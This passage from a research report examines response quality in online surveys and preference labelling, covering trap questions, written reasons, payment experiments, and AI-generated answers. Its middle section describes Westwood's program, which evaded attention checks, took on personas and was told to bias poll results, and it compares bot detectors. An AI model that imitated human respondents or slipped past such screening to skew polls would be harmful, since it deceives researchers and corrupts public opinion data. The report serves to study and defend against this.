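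Among respondents who gave their age as under 30, 12% claimed the licence. Pew Research Center suggests that bogus respondents may claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers particularly want people from those groups. In Pew's surveys of randomly recruited people, very few respondents of any age gave such implausible sets of answers, so being young does not explain the false claims.

In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew repeated the question with a randomly recruited panel and found 3%. By the formula above, yes-saying by about 18% of the opt-in poll's young respondents would explain the whole gap.

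Mercer also measured how well the trap questions worked. Before screening, 7% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions, including 10% of those under 30 and 13% of Hispanic respondents. Removing everyone who fell for a trap cut the overall figure to 1%, but a drop was almost inevitable because the traps catch people who tend to say yes. On two more independent measures, the advantage of appearing first in a list of options fell from 7 percentage points to 3, and nonsensical or irrelevant written answers fell from 12% to 7%, so much of the careless answering remained. A commercial screening service flagged 48% of the sample, compared with 18% for the traps, but produced a similar improvement, so it probably removed many genuine respondents.

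Careless answers can also look like a political preference. People who said yes to ten or more questions favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points, a lead that the order of the names does not explain. In earlier surveys about the 2020 election, similar respondents favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many of them name the winner. In the 2024 data, their answers happened to offset a surplus of Harris supporters among the genuine respondents. The unscreened poll showed a tie, and removing the people caught by the traps put Harris 3 points ahead, further from the actual result.

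### Asking for reasons

Writing a relevant reason is harder than clicking a button without reading. When Pew asked what politicians should know about people's own situation, some respondents wrote "Pizza" or "Excellent quality". Written reasons can also help identify careful people who failed other tests. *Whose View of Safety?* manually reviewed evaluators who were automatically flagged for speed, inconsistency or failed checks, and could keep those who had written thoughtful comments. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences between AI responses, checked written justifications as well as attention tests. It mostly gave evaluators more guidance, but removed over 350 who failed several checks.

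Reasons can also separate mistakes from defensible differences among people who did try. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for this purpose, VariErr, which Chew and colleagues later reanalysed. Four evaluators trained in computational linguistics each labelled 500 sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither), and could choose more than one label. They wrote a sentence to explain each choice, giving 1,933 explanations in total. They did this as they chose each label, because reasons supplied later may not be the original ones.

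The evaluators later judged their own and each other's explanations, mixed together and shown without names. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, for example, the first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5.

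| Label | Explanation | Did its author still accept it? | Other evaluators who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

The entailment label was clearly a mistake. The contradiction label counts as an error because its author abandoned it, even though two colleagues found the reasoning sound.

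Evaluators stood by 89% of their own explanations, and a majority of the other evaluators accepted 83%. The evaluators had used 878 labels, counting each label once per sentence pair, and 129 of these were errors. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so about two-thirds of the labels beyond one per pair remained. It also raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Most of the variation on these deliberately ambiguous sentences was therefore defensible, though a substantial part was error.

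The definition has weaknesses. An evaluator may reject a badly worded explanation even though the label was right. Reading other people's arguments can also change someone's mind even if their first answer wasn't a mistake.

### Finding the errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the 129 errors without asking the evaluators who made them. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. One older method, Datamaps, trains a small language model on the labels and flags those to which the model consistently assigns a low probability. GPT-4 instead scored how much sense each of the evaluators' explanations made.

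*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) removed the human explanations as well. It had open-weight language models write reasons for every possible label and then score those reasons. The table gives the best result for each method.

| How the labels were ranked | Errors among the 100 most suspicious |
|---|---|
| At random | 15 |
| Datamaps | 24 |
| Reasons written and scored by a language model (Zuo and colleagues) | 31 |
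| Fewest votes among 100 crowdworkers | 35 |
| Fewest votes among the four evaluators | 42 |
| GPT-4's scores for the human explanations | 46 |
| The other evaluators' judgements of the explanations | 47 |

Using even the best of these rankings would discard 53 defensible labels to remove 47 errors, and would leave 82 errors in place. Ranking by votes among the four evaluators, with Datamaps to break ties, gave a better ranking overall than the other evaluators' judgements alone. Both studies used language models well behind today's, so current ones may do better.

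Zuo and colleagues then trained small models on the cleaned data and tested how well they predicted the answers of 100 crowdworkers. Removing the labels that the language models rejected made the small models better at predicting which labels people would choose. On one test the score rose from 0.58 to as much as 0.64. But it generally did not make them better at predicting how people would divide among those labels, and often made them worse. The second prediction matters more to a team that wants to preserve disagreement. Removing the errors that evaluators had found in their own work made both predictions worse. This may be due more to the test than to the removal of errors, because the crowd's answers presumably contain the same kinds of mistake.

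The language models also wrote reasons for almost every label they were given, including ones no human had chosen. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. Zuo and colleagues warn that using models to judge reasons could marginalise minority views, and suggest keeping low-scoring labels for further review.

### What reasons cost and leave out

In VariErr, each evaluator spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining, and another 15 judging explanations. The total was 164 hours for 500 items, or about 20 minutes per item. At that rate, 100,000 items would take nearly 33,000 hours. A team with a large dataset could ask for reasons only on a sample, or only where evaluators disagree, as long as evaluators explain their choices before learning which items are disputed.

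Some real preferences are also hard to put into words. An evaluator may prefer one reply's tone but be unable to say more than "it sounds better". A team that rejects such reasons will favour articulate people and native speakers, as well as qualities that are easy to name, such as length or factual detail. A vague reason is only weak evidence of carelessness, much weaker than a reason that praises something neither reply contains.

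## Answers written by AI

Attention checks, repeated questions and written reasons are all used to detect signs of effort, but an evaluator can now use a chatbot to produce those signs without reading the item. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review in a psychology journal, concludes that researchers can no longer rely on careful, coherent answers as evidence of good data.

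An evaluator who pastes two responses into a chatbot and copies its verdict has given a careless answer that reads like a thoughtful one. But someone who forms a view and asks a chatbot to word it still holds that view. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of the Prolific workers they surveyed had used AI to help with open-ended questions. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, according to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, describe a continuum from this kind of help to programs that complete a whole study by themselves.

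### What an AI respondent can do

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built such a program. It gives a language model an invented person's age, race, education, income, state and party, along with that person's earlier answers in the survey. Each of the main experiments used 300 of these personas, and Westwood collected 43,800 evaluations in all. The language model used was well behind today's best.

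Westwood tested the program on 20 attention checks, using 300 personas for each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, which gives the study's best-known figure, a 99.8% pass rate. It also never answered yes when asked whether it had visited the Moon or been elected president, so trap questions like Pew's would not catch it.

Westwood then added a short instruction to favour one party. Without it, 38% of the personas backed the Republican candidate for president in 2028. That share rose to 97% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The personas' stated party hardly changed, so adjusting the sample to have the right mix of Democrats and Republicans would not remove the bias.

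A close poll takes few such answers to reverse. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have put the other candidate ahead. The number depends on the size of the poll and the lead:

fake answers needed ≈ number of respondents × lead

In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, and 52 answers would overturn a lead of just over three points. So few answers would be enough because the polls were close. Fifty-two people lying would have had the same effect, but one person with a program could supply all 52 answers.

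The program could also bias an experiment without being instructed to. Westwood repeated a study of whether people support a military strike more readily against a non-democracy than against a democracy. Among the personas, 57% supported a strike against the non-democracy and 23% supported one against the democracy, a gap of 34 points. In an earlier study with human respondents, the gap was 9 points (50% and 41%). When asked, the program usually identified the hypothesis correctly, and its answers exaggerated the expected result, whereas random answers would have shrunk the gap. In a second experiment, on welfare, the exaggeration was only about 3 points.

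None of this shows that such programs have entered real polls. Westwood generated most of the answers directly from the model, without a survey website, and did not test the program inside a live panel. An operator would also need panel accounts, and the panel would have to select them. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a program that completes a survey when given a link from one that survives in a managed panel, where the company tracks each account's history and devices. Westwood demonstrated only the first, which is easier. The distinction is sound, although one of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

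### What workers do

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed AI use directly in 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories and records of completed studies. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 12,564 overlapped in time with a message to ChatGPT. The researchers used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT's output had contributed to an answer, and its classifications agreed fairly well with a human check of 100 submissions (kappa 0.76).

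ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1%, with no detectable rise over more than three years. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, the top 5% (21 people) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each, compared with about 7 each for everyone else.

Clients approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, almost exactly the rate for unassisted ones. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI. More than half of the assisted submissions involved a subjective or personal answer, such as a preference or an evaluation. About half involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats, which Prolific's AI detector does not screen.

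The 1% is a share of submissions, whereas the 34% that Zhang, Xu and Alvero found is a share of people, including those who used AI only once. People also seem to under-report. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers by Sehgal and colleagues, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study, though about 63% used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, as 68% of the donors had, the true figure would be at least 43%. Many workers may have forgotten, since the donors averaged more than 1,700 submissions.

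Other researchers have looked for signs of AI in their own surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests designed to catch AI agents, which are programs that operate a web browser on their own. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a third study, which Prolific funded and ran with its own detector.

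| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with ChatGPT's help | Not studied | 1% (Prolific) |
| Xu and Malkin | People who seemed to use AI | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | People who failed an AI test | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% |
| Prolific's study | Responses flagged as not human | 16% | Under 1% (12 companies) |

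Humans account for some of these failures. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also gave their survey to 211 people in person, and 2.4% of them failed, which was not significantly different from the 6% on Prolific. People at home may also look up answers or paste in their own text. In Prolific's study, the flagged responses were of poor quality and looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Mechanical Turk did worst in all three studies that included it, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

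### Why both findings can be right

Cost may explain part of the gap between what Westwood showed a determined operator could do and what Sehgal and colleagues found ordinary workers did. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues invited experts to build agents that could complete their survey undetected. Their tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. The tests never caught a seventh, whose designer knew them and could practise on them, but that agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Westwood had put the cost of running an agent on a typical survey at about 5 cents, but without these newer tests to pass.

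Fraud for money makes no sense at the higher price. But someone who wants to change a poll doesn't need a profit, and 52 answers at $6.23 each come to $324, plus the cost of obtaining accounts.

Donated chat histories could not reveal such an operator, who would be unlikely to share them. They may also miss ordinary use, because 76.5% of donors used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers did not collect those conversations. Of 2,884 eligible people, only 767 donated their chats, and 425 of those later added their submission records. Heavy users of AI had a reason to refuse. Donors who declined to add their submission records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is reassuring, but this comparison excludes everyone who did not donate their chats.

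So few workers account for most of the AI use that missing a handful of them can noticeably lower the measured rate. Ten more workers like the top 21 would have raised it from 1% to about 1.3%. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably overstates AI use on Prolific as a whole.

### Many people, one model

When many people consult the same model, their answers become more alike. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared human answers from three studies conducted before ChatGPT's release with AI-generated text. The AI text was more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. Zulkey reports that the human answers contained more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. AI-written answers could therefore make hostility look rarer than it is.

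Xu and Malkin found a similar pattern among real workers, whom they asked about privacy and drones. The flagged answers mentioned more themes than the others (a median of four against one) but were more alike in meaning. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged people named a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153. However, 41 of the 46 came from Mechanical Turk, so differences between the sites may explain part of the gap.

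The same can happen with choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, a chatbot always picks A, and a fraction a of evaluators copy the chatbot whatever they would have chosen themselves:

share choosing A = (1 − a) × 0.6 + a

If 1% of evaluators copy, the share is 60.4%, and nobody would notice. If 30% copy, the share is 72%, and the chance that two evaluators agree rises from 52% to 60%. The copiers have the same effect as planted voters, though none of them intend to change the result. A reliability model could increase this effect by treating the copiers' agreement with each other as a sign of accuracy.

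### One operator, many personas

An operator can fake disagreement by giving an AI program many personas. Westwood's personas gave different opinions depending on their party and wrote in different styles depending on their education, so a few hundred answers from one program could pass for the views of a few hundred people.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared the standard deviations of AI personas' answers and human answers to each question. The typical AI standard deviation was 49%, 58% and 63% of the human one in three datasets, and 99% in a fourth, which had only four questions on US politics. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes too little variance as a consistent finding in this field and says simulated samples flatten or caricature groups.

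AI answers can have a realistic spread and still not match people's actual opinions. In one of the datasets, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance around the average answer persisted. Most of this lasting variance was specific to particular questions. For example, one person may like jazz and dislike cilantro more than most people do, without answering everything high or low. The AI had a description of each person but not their answers to these questions, and it recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences.

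Ahn and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained further on people's survey answers. In one dataset, the further training raised the spread of the AI answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences as it had before the training. A team that checked only whether answers varied as much as human ones would have preferred the model that represented individuals worse.

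Personas could also mislead the NUTMEG model, which assumes that each group holds a single view. A persona that caricatures its group fits this assumption better than a real member does, so the model might rate the persona as unusually careful.

### Detecting text and weighting answers

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) mixed AI-written answers into surveys from before 2020, whose original answers were certainly human, and tested six detectors on them. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, the best detector for each survey scored 0.81 to 0.93 on answers that AI had written from scratch, and 0.64 to 0.74 on human answers that AI had polished. The best detectors averaged 0.61 against AI agents that imitated a particular respondent throughout a survey.

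Looking at each respondent's answers together worked better. People skip optional questions and mix very short answers with long ones, while the agents' answers tended to be more uniform. A detector based on these patterns averaged 0.75. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people, it caught 28% of the agents, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors. The detector needs several written answers from each respondent, so it can't help with ratings or choices alone.

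When AI answers are rare, most of the respondents such a detector flags are human. Among 1,000 respondents of whom 10 are AI agents, it would flag about 3 agents and 50 people. A team can weight each answer by the estimated probability that it came from a person instead of deleting all 53. The flagged answers are about 95% likely to be human, so they would keep nearly all their weight, and any unusual opinions among them would still count.

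Weighting helps much less when a sample is badly contaminated. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 respondents are agents that always choose A, and 60% of the people choose A. The raw share is 76%. Deleting everyone the detector flags lowers it only to 73%, and weighting only to 74%, because the detector misses most of the agents. The weights also depend on how common AI answers are in the sample, which a team rarely knows.

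### Typing, timing and human errors

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that typing records were the most effective single test. The records flagged none of the people tested in person and every commercial agent working alone, but missed more than a third of the runs in which a person helped one of the agents. They also can't identify someone who reads a chatbot's verdict and clicks a button. A single copy or paste is weak evidence of AI use, since 31% of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted something at least once.

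Blocking copy and paste didn't solve the problem either. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27.5% may still have used AI.

Response time is weaker evidence of AI use. In the same study, people flagged for AI use took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, so a rule against fast answers would not single them out. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that unusual response times in one of their Prolific datasets came from bots. A critic replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual times do not imply bots, and the group conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their evidence was insufficient.

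*Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities* (Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) proposes tests that exploit the limits of human reasoning instead of AI's weaknesses, such as a question that most people get wrong and a language model gets right. But Westwood's program declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people. *CogArena* (2026) put AI agents through behavioural experiments and found that they reproduced some typical human patterns and missed others, depending on the task and the model.

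These tests can also exclude people who reason well. If 70% of people make a certain error, a single question flags the other 30%. Flagging only those who avoid three such errors would reduce that share to 2.7% if the errors were unrelated, but people who are good at one puzzle are likely to be good at the others, so the actual share would probably be higher.

### Checking who is answering

Identity verification makes it harder for one operator to run many accounts. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, cites bank-grade identity checks and more than 50 screening checks. In Xu and Malkin's study, 41% of Mechanical Turk participants in the basic survey shared closely related network addresses, a possible sign of coordination, while none on Prolific did. But Westwood points out that verification can confirm that a person started a survey without showing who finished it, and that it raises privacy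 concerns on sensitive topics. It also doesn't stop real people from consulting a chatbot.

For those people, Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine signs of quality across many studies. Excluding the top 5% of workers would have cut the AI-assisted share from 1% to 0.4%, if the platform could have identified them in advance.

Asking people not to use AI may help too. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific workers they had asked not to use it and 4 of the 50 they had not asked, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive. Rilla and colleagues cite another experiment in which up to 24% used AI despite such a request. Clearer questions may also reduce AI use, since many of the workers who reported using AI to Zhang, Xu and Alvero said they did so when the instructions were unclear.

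## Comparing paid with unpaid evaluators

Attention checks and typing records can show signs that an evaluator is trying. A payment experiment instead uses money to change how hard evaluators try and measures the effect on their answers. Paying people to take care should reduce disagreement caused by some of them not reading, but make little difference to disagreement caused by their wanting different things from a chatbot. Disagreement that remains despite the payment may therefore be genuine, though it may also remain because the bonus was too small or the task too hard for extra effort to help.

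### Three kinds of payment

Paying evaluators can mean paying them to take part, paying them more, or paying them for accuracy. Crowdsourcing sites pay people to take part, while Arena's visitors vote without pay. A client might pay more by offering 20 cents per comparison instead of 10. Paying for accuracy usually means giving a bonus for right answers, often to gold questions.

Pay for accuracy is the only one of the three that gives evaluators a direct reason to read. At a flat 10 cents per comparison, someone who takes 90 seconds over each one earns $4 an hour, and someone who takes 10 seconds earns $36. Raising the rate to 20 cents doubles both figures, so careful people now give up $64 an hour instead of $32. The risk that the client will reject their work is what keeps them from rushing.

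Paying evaluators for accuracy requires a correct answer to check against, but questions about which reply is better often don't have one. A team can pay for accuracy on gold questions, which have known answers, and hope that evaluators take the same extra care on the other items, or it can use payment rules that need no answer key.

### One pool, divided at random

A team can't measure the effect of pay by comparing a public leaderboard's unpaid visitors with paid crowdworkers, because the two groups differ in other ways too. Suppose 60% of the visitors and 45% of the crowdworkers prefer short replies. The gap may exist because more of the visitors are programmers, in which case it would remain if the team paid both groups or neither.

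The team should recruit everyone on the same terms and use a computer to choose at random who gets paid. To include an unpaid group, it can invite volunteers and then offer money to a random half of those who agree. The result applies to people who volunteer. Crowdworkers may react differently and would need a separate experiment.

Dropout can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people, of whom 300 skim. Everyone in the paid group finishes, but 200 of the unpaid skimmers get bored and leave. Skimmers now make up 30% of the paid group and 12.5% of the unpaid group (100 of 800), so pay appears to have made people careless although nobody changed their behaviour. Reporting how many people in each group finished would reveal the uneven dropout. Paid people may also do more items than unpaid ones and tire towards the end, so comparing the same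 number of items from each person is fairer.

### What changes in the answers

Suppose careful evaluators split 60/40 between responses A and B and always repeat their choice. Among unpaid evaluators, 30% flip a coin instead of reading. Payment cuts that to 10%. If g is the share who flip a coin, then:

share choosing A = (1 − g) × 0.6 + g/2

repeat consistency = (1 − g) + g/2 = 1 − g/2

| | Unpaid | Paid |
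|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who flip a coin | 30% | 10% |
| Share choosing A | 57% | 59% |
| Chance that two people agree | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Repeat consistency | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Payment has removed two-thirds of the careless answers, yet people agree hardly any more than before, because a divided public already disagrees almost as often as people flipping coins. If 95% of careful people preferred A, the same payment would raise the chance of agreement from 0.70 to 0.83. A team can therefore use agreement to detect the effect of pay on items where careful people mostly agree, but not on contested items, where it most wants to know the cause of disagreement.

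Repeat consistency reveals it on both, so the experiment needs repeated items. To have an 80% chance of detecting the move from 57% to 59% at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 9,500 people in each group. To detect the rise in consistency from 0.85 to 0.95, it would need only about 140 in each group, each answering one pair twice.

The repeated answers also allow a useful check. A consistency of 0.85 implies that 30% flip a coin, since g = 2 × (1 − 0.85). The team can then remove the coin-flippers from the vote:

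share of careful people choosing A = (share choosing A − g/2) / (1 − g)

The corrected share is 60% in both the unpaid group (0.42/0.70) and the paid group (0.54/0.90). If the two shares had differed by more than chance would explain, pay would have changed something other than how often evaluators answered at random.

Even careful evaluators sometimes change their answers. If they repeat themselves only 80% of the time, consistency is 0.71 in the unpaid group and 0.77 in the paid group, and the team needs about 830 people in each group to detect the difference. The calculation above then mistakes these changes for coin-flipping and puts the careless shares at 58% and 46%, when they are really 30% and 10%. It also puts the careful vote for A at 67%, which is wrong, but the error is the same in both groups, so the check still works. Dividing 2 × 0.77 − 1 by 2 × 0.71 − 1 still gives the correct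 ratio of careful people in the paid group to those in the unpaid group, 1.29 (90% against 70%). This assumes that pay doesn't make careful people more consistent, which it might if they read more closely.

### People who always press the same button

The calculation no longer holds if careless people follow a fixed pattern instead of flipping a coin, for example by always pressing the left-hand button when A always appears on the left.

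| | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who always press left | 30% | 10% |
| Share choosing A | 72% | 64% |
| Repeat consistency, same order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeat consistency, sides swapped | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If a team repeats questions with the options in the same order, everyone answers consistently, so carelessness seems to be absent. Support for A falls by 8 points when people are paid, and the team could easily conclude that money changed their opinions. Only by repeating questions with the options swapped can the team identify people who press the same button regardless of the options.

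The team can estimate both kinds of carelessness by repeating some pairs in the same order and others with the sides swapped. Evaluators who answer at random contradict themselves half the time in either case. Those who always press the same button never contradict themselves when the order stays the same and always do when it is swapped. If evaluators contradict themselves on 10% of the unswapped repeats and 20% of the swapped ones, then 20% answer at random and 10% always press the same button. Some careful evaluators favor the reply they read first when the two are close in quality. This method would count them as always pressing the same button, so the swapped pairs should include some with a clear difference in quality.

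With ratings, the nearest equivalent is to reverse the scale so that 5 appears where 1 was. Someone who always clicks the far right then gives a 5 and a 1. But someone who always clicks the middle gives a 3 both times, and a careful person who doesn't notice the reversal will look careless.

### Volunteers and paid workers in search of planets

*Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) directly compared volunteers with paid workers, using a task from Planet Hunters, a website whose volunteers look for planets around distant stars. The Kepler space telescope measured each star's brightness about every half hour. Volunteers study a graph of about 35 days of these measurements and draw a box around each slight dip that could be a planet passing in front of the star.

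The dips are often faint, so even attentive people can miss some and imagine others. But the researchers knew many of the right answers because the Planet Hunters team had added artificial dips to real graphs. Mao and colleagues used 250 of these graphs and 750 others with no known planets.

Workers recruited on Mechanical Turk were randomly assigned to be paid per graph, per minute or per box drawn. Their pay did not depend on accuracy. To prevent the crudest abuses, workers had to spend at least five seconds on each graph, could draw at most eight boxes on it, and were cut off after three minutes of inactivity.

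In a pilot, the researchers set each fee so that someone who worked like a volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour. All the paid workers went faster than volunteers, and those paid per box also drew more boxes, earning $10.99 an hour on average and in some cases over $30. Workers then compared their earnings on internet forums. For the main experiment, the researchers cut the fees per box and per graph, asked people not to discuss the task, and recruited 356 new workers, who examined more than 17,000 graphs.

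| | Average hourly pay | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | None | 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Fee per box | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Fee per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Fee per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers paid per box drew 41% more boxes than those paid per minute, but their recall, the share of artificial dips they found, was no higher. Their precision, the share of their boxes that contained an artificial dip, was significantly lower at every level of difficulty except the hardest. Mao and colleagues had predicted that workers paid per box might "see" more planets without being openly dishonest, because nobody can be sure about a faint dip.

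The precision figures probably understate how much paying per box distorted people's answers. Three-quarters of the graphs had no artificial dips, and the rest had at most six. Even if each of the rest had six, workers paid by the minute would have found an average of only 0.75 dips per graph (0.25 × 6 × 0.497). Their precision across all graphs would then be at most 55%, but the published figure is 71%. The published figures therefore seem to leave out boxes drawn on graphs with no artificial dips, all of which were presumably wrong.

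Workers paid per graph were the fastest and had the lowest recall, by a wide margin on the hardest graphs. Workers paid per minute took over 60% longer on each graph and were the most precise overall. Average hourly earnings were similar, so the payment method affected the work more than the amount did.

The volunteers did about as well as the paid workers, and difficulty affected them less. Their precision was lower than that of workers paid per graph or per minute on the easiest graphs, but higher than that of workers paid per graph or per box on the hardest. This part of the study wasn't an experiment, so we can't be sure enthusiasm explains these results. The volunteers had chosen the site, and some were amateur astronomers who wrote their own software to analyse the data. They also used a different interface and tutorial, and answered extra questions that may account for some of the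 50 seconds they spent per graph.

Mao and colleagues also asked the paid workers why they stopped. Many said they were unsure of the quality of their work. Some feared a rejection, which would lower their approval rate, and others did not want to submit bad work. So people on a flat fee already have reasons to be careful. An experiment that adds an accuracy bonus on such a site measures only the bonus's additional effect. If it finds no effect, carelessness may already have been low.

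### Higher pay and better work

Raising a flat rate of pay mostly increases how much work people do. In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people who earned more per task completed more tasks but did not do them better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) found something similar, according to Mao and colleagues' review of earlier research.

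The same review describes an experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) with bonuses for accuracy. The size of the bonus made no difference by itself, but quality rose when the bonus went up during a session and fell when it went down. This fits Mason and Watts's explanation, because people who see the rate change have something to compare it with. If a team has every evaluator judge some items at a low rate and others at a high one, the results will include the evaluators' reaction to the change. Keeping each evaluator on a single rate avoids this.

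Mason and Watts found that the payment scheme mattered more than the rate. Workers paid only after completing a whole batch did better work for less money than workers paid for each item.

Paying for accuracy has a better record than paying higher flat rates, but the results are mixed. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk in which bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. Other experiments found no effect. Some of this variation is expected, because effort helps more on some tasks than on others. A proofreader who slows down will catch more spelling mistakes, but someone who has never studied medicine won't judge a claim about drug interactions any better by rereading it.

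If pay doesn't change how much evaluators disagree, the result is hard to interpret. Evaluators may have been careful already, or the payment may have failed to make careless people try. If a team raises its flat rate from 10 to 20 cents and sees the same disagreement, the research on flat rates suggests that carelessness could be as common as before. The team needs separate evidence that pay increased effort, such as better answers to gold questions or more consistent answers to repeated questions, before treating the remaining disagreement as genuine.

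### Belief or party loyalty

Political scientists have looked for strategic answers by paying people for accuracy. Americans who support the president's party tend to report a healthier economy than its opponents do, even when the question has a factual answer. People on either side may believe their answers or may be giving them to support their party.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested this in nationally representative surveys in 2004 and 2008, while the Republican George W. Bush was president. Each survey asked five factual questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to discourage looking up answers. Randomly chosen respondents received $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008.

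The researchers divided the wrong answers into those that suited the respondent's party and those that went against it. For a Democrat, for example, overstating unemployment suited the party. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the shares of the two kinds of wrong answer.

| | Wrong, suits own party | Correct | Wrong, against own party | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
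| Payment for correct answers | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |

Payment reduced the bias by an estimated 5.4 points, or almost half. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about 10 points.

In 2008, another random group was not paid but was told that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was very important to the researchers. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for people who could earn $2 per answer and 9.9 for those who received neither the message nor the money. Asking people to be accurate seems to have worked about as well as paying them, and it costs nothing. Mentioning President Bush in the questions roughly halved the effect of both treatments, though that change could be due to chance.

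*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reached a similar conclusion from separate experiments. Small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Paying for "don't know" matters because people who don't know the answer could otherwise earn money only by guessing.

It is harder to tell why people answered wrongly when they weren't paid. They may have known the right answer and given another out of loyalty to their party. Prior and colleagues point out that they may instead have not known the answer and taken a shortcut, guessing that unemployment was high because the other party held the White House. Payment could then have made them think harder and guess differently. In this report's terms, the loyal answer is strategic and the shortcut is careless, and payment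 reduces both. Payment mainly affected people who knew a lot about politics. This fits the first explanation, because such people are more likely to know the inconvenient answer, but it also fits the second, because they have more knowledge to draw on when they think harder.

Payment can also make sincere people hide what they believe. Someone convinced that the government falsifies its unemployment figures can collect $2 by giving the official number. In that case the payment makes the answer strategic, and the narrower gap between paid answers understates how much people disagree.

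The finding also does not apply to every political question. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), the political scientist Adam Berinsky tried several ways to discourage insincere answers about the rumours that Barack Obama is a Muslim and that US officials knew of the September 11 attacks in advance. The answers barely changed, and Berinsky concluded that most people who endorsed the rumours believed them.

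### Paying people who check AI output

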